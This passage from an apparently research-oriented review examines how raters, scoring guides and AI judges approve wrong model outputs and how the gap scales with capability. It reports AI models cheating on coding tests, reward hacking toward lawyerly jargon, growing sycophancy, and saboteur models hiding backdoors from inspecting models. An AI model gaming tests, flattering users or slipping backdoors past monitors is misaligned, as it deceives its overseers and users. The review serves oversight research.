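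Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that current methods can recombine the parts when the uncertainties are correlated. If each of ten checks misses a fault 30% of the time and the misses are independent, all ten miss about six faults in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that is false 10% of the time, and fail whenever it is false, at least 10% of faults get through. Someone has to judge how much the checks depend on one another, and that may be as hard as answering the original question.

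### Experts, tests, scoring guides and AI judges

A developer can also replace ordinary raters. The table compares four substitutes, each of which can approve a wrong output, but for different reasons.

| Substitute | What it can check | Main cost | How a model can satisfy it without being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired experts | Substance, within their own field | High hourly pay | By making errors that the experts also miss |
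| Automatic tests | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Writing thorough tests | By handling only those inputs, or by tampering with the tests |
| Written scoring guide | The qualities it lists | Experts' time to write it, then raters' time to apply it | By supplying the listed features without the substance |
| AI judge | Any output it can read, in large numbers | Expert labels to test it against | By exploiting its tastes, or errors it shares with the model |

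Hired experts may see past presentation that impresses other people. In Yao and colleagues' comparison of medical research analyses, non-experts rated one model's outputs 1.68 points higher on a seven-point scale when it had the package of research procedures, but experts rated them no higher. This is only an illustration, because it compares one output without the package to two with it, and the two experts showed no consistent agreement. Experts are most useful for questions in their own field that have a definite answer, where others can check their verdicts. The earlier studies found that experts often value different things in long answers.

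Automatic tests cost little to run, so a developer can apply them to every output during training, and a persuasive explanation doesn't affect their results. But they miss errors they don't check for. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained on two easy tests got better at passing them without writing more correct programs. A model with access to the test files may also cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. A developer should keep some tests where the model can't see or change them, and include a few impossible tasks to find out whether it cheats.

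#### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Scoring guides turn quality into a list of features, and a model may learn to produce only those features. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) demonstrated an extreme case in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was an automatic score that counted citations, legal jargon and words, weighting citations most and length least. Correctness did not affect the reward.

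During training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The average response grew from 107 words to 193, and the number of legal terms per response rose more than tenfold.

The whole fall in accuracy came from responses that left out the required answer line, so it does not show that the model's legal judgement got worse. The model's instructions were to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the researchers counted a response without this line as wrong. The share of responses with the line fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Among the roughly 35 that still had it, 65.7% were right, compared with 55.6% before training. With so few responses, that apparent improvement could easily be chance.

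The software also stopped every response at 256 tokens, although the reward was set to keep rising with length beyond that limit. By the end of training, responses were reaching the limit, so the answer line may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether this happened or the model learned to avoid committing to an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help settle this. They also trained only one model, in a single run.

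The experiment shows that a reward for features that often accompany good work can rise while the model becomes useless for the task. It doesn't show that people would approve of the longer responses, because no human raters took part. A sensible scoring guide would at least require an answer, but it could still reward citations that nobody looks up. The researchers' software found 12 case names in one set of responses from the trained model, and all 12 passed an automatic check of their form. One of them, "Bowers v. Hardy", resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*, and only a search of a legal database could show whether such a citation was sound.

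Adding a reward for correct answers would help only if it were large enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the style features, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so a correct short answer would need a bonus of more than 2 points to score as high. The researchers also recommend asking for the answer first and no longer rewarding unwarranted length.

The score they designed to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly also failed. It depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already encouraging, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum and the score could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. A check on training needs to use information that isn't already part of the reward.

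#### From expert reasoning to an AI judge

A more careful way to write a scoring guide starts with how experts reach their verdicts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Senior experts examine real AI outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews. A small team turns the recurring steps in their reasoning into written standards. Other experts apply the standards to a set of outputs, and engineers adjust an AI judge until its verdicts match the experts' verdicts about as well as those match one another. The judge can then score new outputs without the experts.

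The company tested the method on AI-written news reports. For neutrality, two experts using the standards reached 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' agreed verdicts. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. A leading model without the standards did much worse at judging the quality of sources. Most of the paper's writers work for the company, which has an interest in the result.

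These figures measure agreement with experts. If the experts share a mistake, the judge will learn it. When a larger panel still can't agree, the company takes a majority vote, so the judge may also treat a contested view as settled. This is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce a stated editorial policy, but it doesn't establish that the label is true.

GPT-4o did about as well as people in Findeis and colleagues' test with planted errors, but AI judges can have stronger style preferences than people do, as the earlier comparison of formatted and plain answers suggested. They may also miss the same things the policy misses. Bowkis and colleagues warn that systems with the same weights or training data tend to make correlated errors, so a second model's approval can add less evidence than it seems to.

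An AI judge that matches experts on existing outputs may stop matching them once a policy is trained against it, because training will push the policy towards outputs that the judge overrates. Goldfarb and colleagues keep their test prompts private so that companies can't tailor models to them. That protects an outside evaluation, but when a developer uses the judge as a reward, the policy can learn from the scores which outputs the judge scores highly. The developer then needs experts to label new outputs throughout training, especially those the judge scores highest, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

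## Estimating how the gap grows with model capability

A developer's forecast of how well raters will judge the next few models' answers depends on which measure of rater error the developer extrapolates. As models improve, the approval-correctness gap can shrink while the false positive rate rises, and the number of wrong answers that raters accept can rise or fall.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and raters accept 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Approval is then 94.5%, so the gap is only 4.5 points, even though raters miss nine errors in ten. If a model is right only 20% of the time and raters accept the same shares, approval is 91% and the gap is 71 points, although the raters are no worse at catching errors.

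The table shows three hypothetical generations of a model whose errors become steadily harder to spot. Raters accept 95% of right answers throughout. In the first three rows, the tasks stay the same, so each generation makes fewer errors. In the last three rows, people give each generation harder tasks, so half of its answers are still wrong.

| Tasks | Generation | Correctness | False positive rate | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | Gap |
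|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 50% | 40% | 20 | 17.5 points |
| Unchanged | 2 | 70% | 60% | 18 | 14.5 points |
| Unchanged | 3 | 90% | 80% | 8 | 3.5 points |
| Harder each time | 1 | 50% | 40% | 20 | 17.5 points |
| Harder each time | 2 | 50% | 60% | 30 | 27.5 points |
| Harder each time | 3 | 50% | 80% | 40 | 37.5 points |

On unchanged tasks, the gap falls by four-fifths even though the false positive rate doubles. The false positive rate starts at 40% and can't exceed 100%, so once the model makes fewer than 20 errors per 100 answers, raters must accept fewer errors per 100 answers than they did at the start. There is no such limit if people keep choosing harder tasks. Even on the unchanged tasks, if people ask the third generation ten times as many questions as the first, they accept four times as many wrong answers in total.

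### Why the gap might widen or narrow

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-run safety research will become harder to catch, and much of their reasoning applies to any work that people judge. Training a model on reviewers' approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. More capable agents also produce more complex work, such as elaborate experiments, which is harder to evaluate. Some of their mistakes may not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer may not think to look for it. Eventually, the work may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

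In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues propose a more general explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A reward compresses truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one score, so very different answers can score the same. A flawed evaluator might give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Intensive training then pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to worsen as models become more capable, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how quickly.

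The gap could also narrow as models improve, because a strong model may already have most of the knowledge a task needs. Even poor labels would then be enough to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues, who introduced weak-to-strong training in 2023, hoped to make use of this. In their experiments, a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. They measure success by the performance gap recovered, which is the strong model's improvement over its weak supervisor divided by the improvement it would have made with correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 75% of the time after training on its labels and 90% after training on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half of the performance gap.

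Better models can also help people check work. Engels, Baek and colleagues suggest, based on the debate results in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), that a model specialised in oversight may remain effective even against extremely persuasive models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields, later experiments or failures in use often expose mistakes that reviewers missed.

More capable models can more easily produce both right answers and convincing wrong ones. The disagreement is largely about which becomes easier faster. The answer may differ from task to task, so it has to be measured.

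### Curves for longer training

The best-known measurements describe what happens as training continues, not as models grow. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the policy's answers with the 6-billion-parameter model.

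They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting model, the large reward model's score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

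The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. The α term gives the early gain and the β term the later loss. In best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimising against them did less damage. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it on samples of up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than is usual for a fitted curve.

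"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested only two sizes of policy, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training. But the gap between the small reward model's score and the large reward model's score was almost the same for both policies, and the large reward model's score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models exploit a flawed reward more, though two sizes can't establish a trend.

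However, these curves show the gap between the proxy's score and simulated approval, because the large reward model stands in for the raters. The experiment never measures correctness. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Their set-up leaves out raters who choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A better reward model would narrow the gap they measured, but it would not correct the raters' mistakes.

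Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into k rounds, each with new ratings, adds β·d·log k to the final score. That score also measures simulated approval, so the gain from new ratings has the same limitation.

Later work has extended the curves, again without human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4 as the judge. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Crude tricks may therefore become less common as models grow, but the finding doesn't show whether subtler ones replace them.

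Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the gain depends on the amount of rating data. Their theory treats the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain from training is at most:

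σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the permitted divergence and the logarithm of the amount of data limits the gain. To use twice the divergence, a developer therefore needs roughly the square of the number of relevant comparisons, for example a million instead of a thousand.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater, smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and a single policy. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. With noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best score reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fit the data almost as well, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish between the two.

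Yet those two curves give different forecasts beyond the tested range, so a good fit within it doesn't settle how large further gains will be. With a thousand times more data than the largest set tested, the √(log M) curve predicts a further gain 0.85 times as large as the one over the tested range, while the log M curve predicts one 1.11 times as large. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

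### Experiments with larger models

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) varied the size of the policy itself by two to four orders of magnitude. The policies were networks that controlled simulated traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and the plane in an Atari game, rather than language models. The researchers wrote nine flawed rewards and computed a true score for each task. Under five of the rewards, the true score fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the fall was sudden.

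In one experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded networks for the average speed of traffic where a ramp joins a highway, although the true aim was short journeys. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their own cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left those cars stuck. Extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted this change, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

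Larger networks didn't always lower the true score. When the flawed reward in the Atari game was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and usually scored more points as well. The result also depended on how capability was increased. With another Atari reward, the true score fell with longer training but not with larger networks.

For language models, the clearest trend with size is in sycophancy. Perez and colleagues (2022) reported that larger models repeated users' opinions more often, in tests of models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to Google's PaLM models, using questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no right answer. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and by a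 further 10.0% between 62 and 540 billion. The second increase was about half the first, although each step made the model about eight times larger.

Human ratings can't explain this trend, because the PaLM models had not gone through RLHF. The study also measured only how often a model's choice matched the user's view, so it doesn't show whether raters would have approved of those choices.

Wei and colleagues also tested plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Almost all the models trained to follow instructions rejected these sums when the user gave no opinion, but models of every size tended to agree with them when the user did. Extra training on claims whose truth didn't depend on the user's opinion nearly eliminated this in the larger models, but it led the smallest model to agree with every false sum. The larger models were therefore easier to correct on matters of fact, even though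 they were more sycophantic on matters of opinion. The training required claims whose answers the researchers already knew, and it worked best when they removed those the model had misjudged.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied both model scale and human judges. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on five kinds of task, from addition to graduate-level science. Larger models were right more often but also left fewer questions unanswered. As a result, the share of wrong answers didn't fall with scale, and it rose considerably among models that had only been pretrained.

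Raters can accept more errors from a model that gives more right answers if it also gives fewer non-answers. Suppose a small model gives 30 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 non-answers to 100 questions, and a larger model gives 60, 35 and 5. If raters accept half of the wrong answers in both cases, they accept 10 errors from the small model and 17.5 from the large one. A researcher who counted non-answers as wrong outputs would also see the false positive rate rise from 14% to 44% with no change in the raters' skill. Studies that compare models of different capability therefore have to report non-answers separately.

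In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants, most of them non-experts, marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They caught errors reliably only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. As the questions got harder, the models made more errors, but participants didn't reject more answers. The study plots these results against question difficulty and leaves the human verdicts out of its plots against computing power. It also excluded models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, so today's leading systems may behave differently.

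### When models do the checking

Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes with capability when the checker and its opponent are both language models. They gave each model one rating for checking and another for getting past checkers. The ratings work like Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. The odds that a checker rated G beats an opponent rated H are 10^((G − H)/400).

The researchers then plotted these ratings against the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena. The fitted curve is flat for models too weak to do the task, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once extra ability no longer helps.

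The slopes differed greatly between tasks. In debates, judges improved with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed constant. In a game where one model hid a backdoor in a program and another inspected the code, the saboteurs improved much faster than the inspectors, mostly because more capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice, so the saboteurs' faster improvement is not strong evidence for a widening gap.

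Human raters don't become more capable each time a new model appears, so for them the growth of the gap depends on the opponent's slope, which is how much a model's rating for getting errors past a checker rises with each point of its general rating. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and raters catch half of a model's convincing errors. They would then catch only 24% of such errors from a model with a general rating 400 points higher. If the slope were zero, they would still catch half. These games don't give the slope for human raters, because every checker was a model.

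An assistant that improves along with the models could make up for some of the loss. Engels and colleagues calculated how often a chain of trusted models would succeed at oversight if each checked a slightly stronger one. Across a difference of 400 points in general rating, the chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in the other three games. The games are simplified, and one is a role-play of an escape from an AI company, so these percentages aren't estimates for real oversight.

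Using Chatbot Arena ratings as the horizontal axis is also a problem for anyone studying approval. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect human preferences instead of intelligence, so a model that had only become better at pleasing voters would count as more capable.

### Why these curves don't give a growth rate

The table sets out what each study varied and who or what did the judging.

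| Study | Horizontal axis | Range | Fitted curve | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Distance from the starting model | Best-of-n samples of up to 60,000 answers | Rises, then falls | 6-billion-parameter reward model |
| Aouad and colleagues | Number of comparisons | 600 to 300,000 | Rises with √(log M) | 70-billion-parameter reward model |
| Pan and colleagues | Size of the policy | Two to four orders of magnitude | None, with sudden drops in four cases of nine | Simulator |
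| Wei and colleagues | Size of the model | 8 to 540 billion parameters | None | Match with the user's view |
| Zhou and colleagues, model errors | Computing power used in training | About 6 × 10²⁰ to 8 × 10²³ operations | Separate trends for models with and without further training | Answer key |
| Zhou and colleagues, human errors | Difficulty of the question | 0 to 100 | None | People |
| Engels and colleagues | Chatbot Arena rating | Chat models up to early 2025 | Flat, rising, flat | Language models |

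Estimating how fast the human gap grows requires human verdicts and gold labels on the same outputs, from models of several sizes. The only row with human judges does not vary model capability. The curves can't be combined into one, because there is no fixed conversion between parameters, Arena points and distance from a starting model. Burns and colleagues' experiments don't supply the missing data either, since their weak supervisors are models, whose mistakes may differ from people's. Wen and colleagues measured both human approval and correctness, but at only one model size for each task, so their results can't give a growth rate.

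Comparing published models of different ages wouldn't solve this, because a 2023 model and a 2026 model differ in their data, training and usually the raters who supplied the feedback, as well as in capability.

### Extending a curve beyond human experts

Even a well-measured curve could give wrong predictions for much larger models. Suppose the false positive rate is 40%, 50% and 60% at three model sizes, each ten times the last. A straight line through these rates reaches 100% after four more tenfold increases. A straight line through their log-odds, which can never reach 100%, gives 88% at the same size. The three measurements fit both lines almost equally well, so they can't show whether raters would catch no errors at that size or about one in eight.

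The behaviour may also change qualitatively, as it did on the simulated highway. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating for a similar reason. They think that their models were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

A different problem arises when models become better than the people who write the answer key. Suppose the key misjudges a share ε of outputs at random, and let c be true correctness. Measured correctness is then c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)ε, so the measured gap exceeds the true one by:

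ε(2c − 1)

An answer key that is wrong 5% of the time adds nothing to the measured gap for a model that is right half the time, but adds 4.8 points for one that is right 98% of the time. A plot of the gap against capability would therefore slope upwards even if raters never made a mistake.

Errors in the answer key can also hide a gap. If experts and raters share a misconception, an answer based on it counts as correct. If training removed a model's other errors, errors of this kind would make up a growing share of those that remain. Once a model surpasses the best experts, either the model or the key may be wrong when they disagree, and experts may be unable to tell which, even if they take more care.

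### A study that would measure the rate

Researchers could measure the rate directly with five models from one family, each with four times as many parameters as the last and the same training data. They would prepare four versions of each model: the starting model, one lightly trained on ratings, one heavily trained on ratings, and one trained on gold labels. The last version would show how much of any change comes from flaws in the ratings.

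To match the training pressure, every policy should train with the same algorithm against the same reward model, and stop at the same distances from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this distance gives clean trends within one method but is a misleading way to compare methods. Larger policies might raise the reward model's score more over the same distance, so the researchers should report a second comparison at equal score gains. A follow-up could use larger reward models for larger policies, as a developer might.

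One pool of raters should judge all twenty versions during the same weeks, in random order, with the same pay and time limit. If they judged the models one after another, the effects of practice or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of model size. A separate group from the same pool could work with an assistant built from a model the same size as the one being judged, to test whether help from models improves as quickly as their work becomes harder to judge.

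The tasks should be questions whose answers become known after the rating, such as whether a software change will cause a failure within three months or what a laboratory will find when it measures a new compound. The gold label then comes from the outcome, so it doesn't depend on experts who know more than the model. Questions that depend mostly on luck, such as who will win a close election, would be unsuitable because a well-reasoned answer can easily prove wrong.

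The study should use two sets of tasks. One set, the same for every model, would show what happens to work that people already give to models. But a model that is right 98% of the time makes only two errors per hundred answers, so measuring a false positive rate on this set would take many answers. The second set should get harder as the models get larger, so that every starting model is right about half the time. The researchers could choose the difficulty for each model by testing it on similar questions whose answers are already known.

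About 400 of each version's 800 outputs on the second set would be wrong, giving each false positive rate a margin of error of about 5 points. A line fitted across the five sizes would estimate the change in this rate per fourfold increase in size to within about 1.5 points. The difference between the slopes of a trained version and the starting model would have a margin of about 2.2 points. The actual margins would be somewhat wider, because verdicts by the same rater or on the same question are correlated.

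This part of the study needs 16,000 judgements. At ten minutes each, they would take about 2,700 hours and cost about $133,000 at Mercor's rate of $50 an hour. The assisted group, the fixed tasks and the training would cost extra. By comparison, Wen and colleagues' human study took 150 hours.

The analysis could fit the false positive rate, f, with a simple equation, adding terms for individual raters and questions:

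log-odds of f = a + b·s + g·d + h·s·d

Here s is the number of fourfold increases in size and d is the distance from the starting model. The constant b shows whether larger models' errors are harder to spot before any preference training, and g shows how training changes this for the smallest model. If more capable models exploit flawed ratings more, h should be positive. If h is zero and g is positive, training makes errors more convincing, but it raises the odds that raters accept them by the same factor at every size. The researchers would then combine f with the measured correctness and the share of right answers accepted to get the gap at each size.

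Before anyone rates the largest model's outputs, the researchers should publish a forecast of its gap based on the four smaller models. They would have reason to extend the curve beyond the largest model only if the forecast proved accurate, and then by perhaps one more step.

The method doesn't work for tasks where nobody can safely learn the correct answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging whether an advanced AI system would misbehave in a setting where it could do serious harm. Nobody can safely deploy the system there just to check whether the raters were right.
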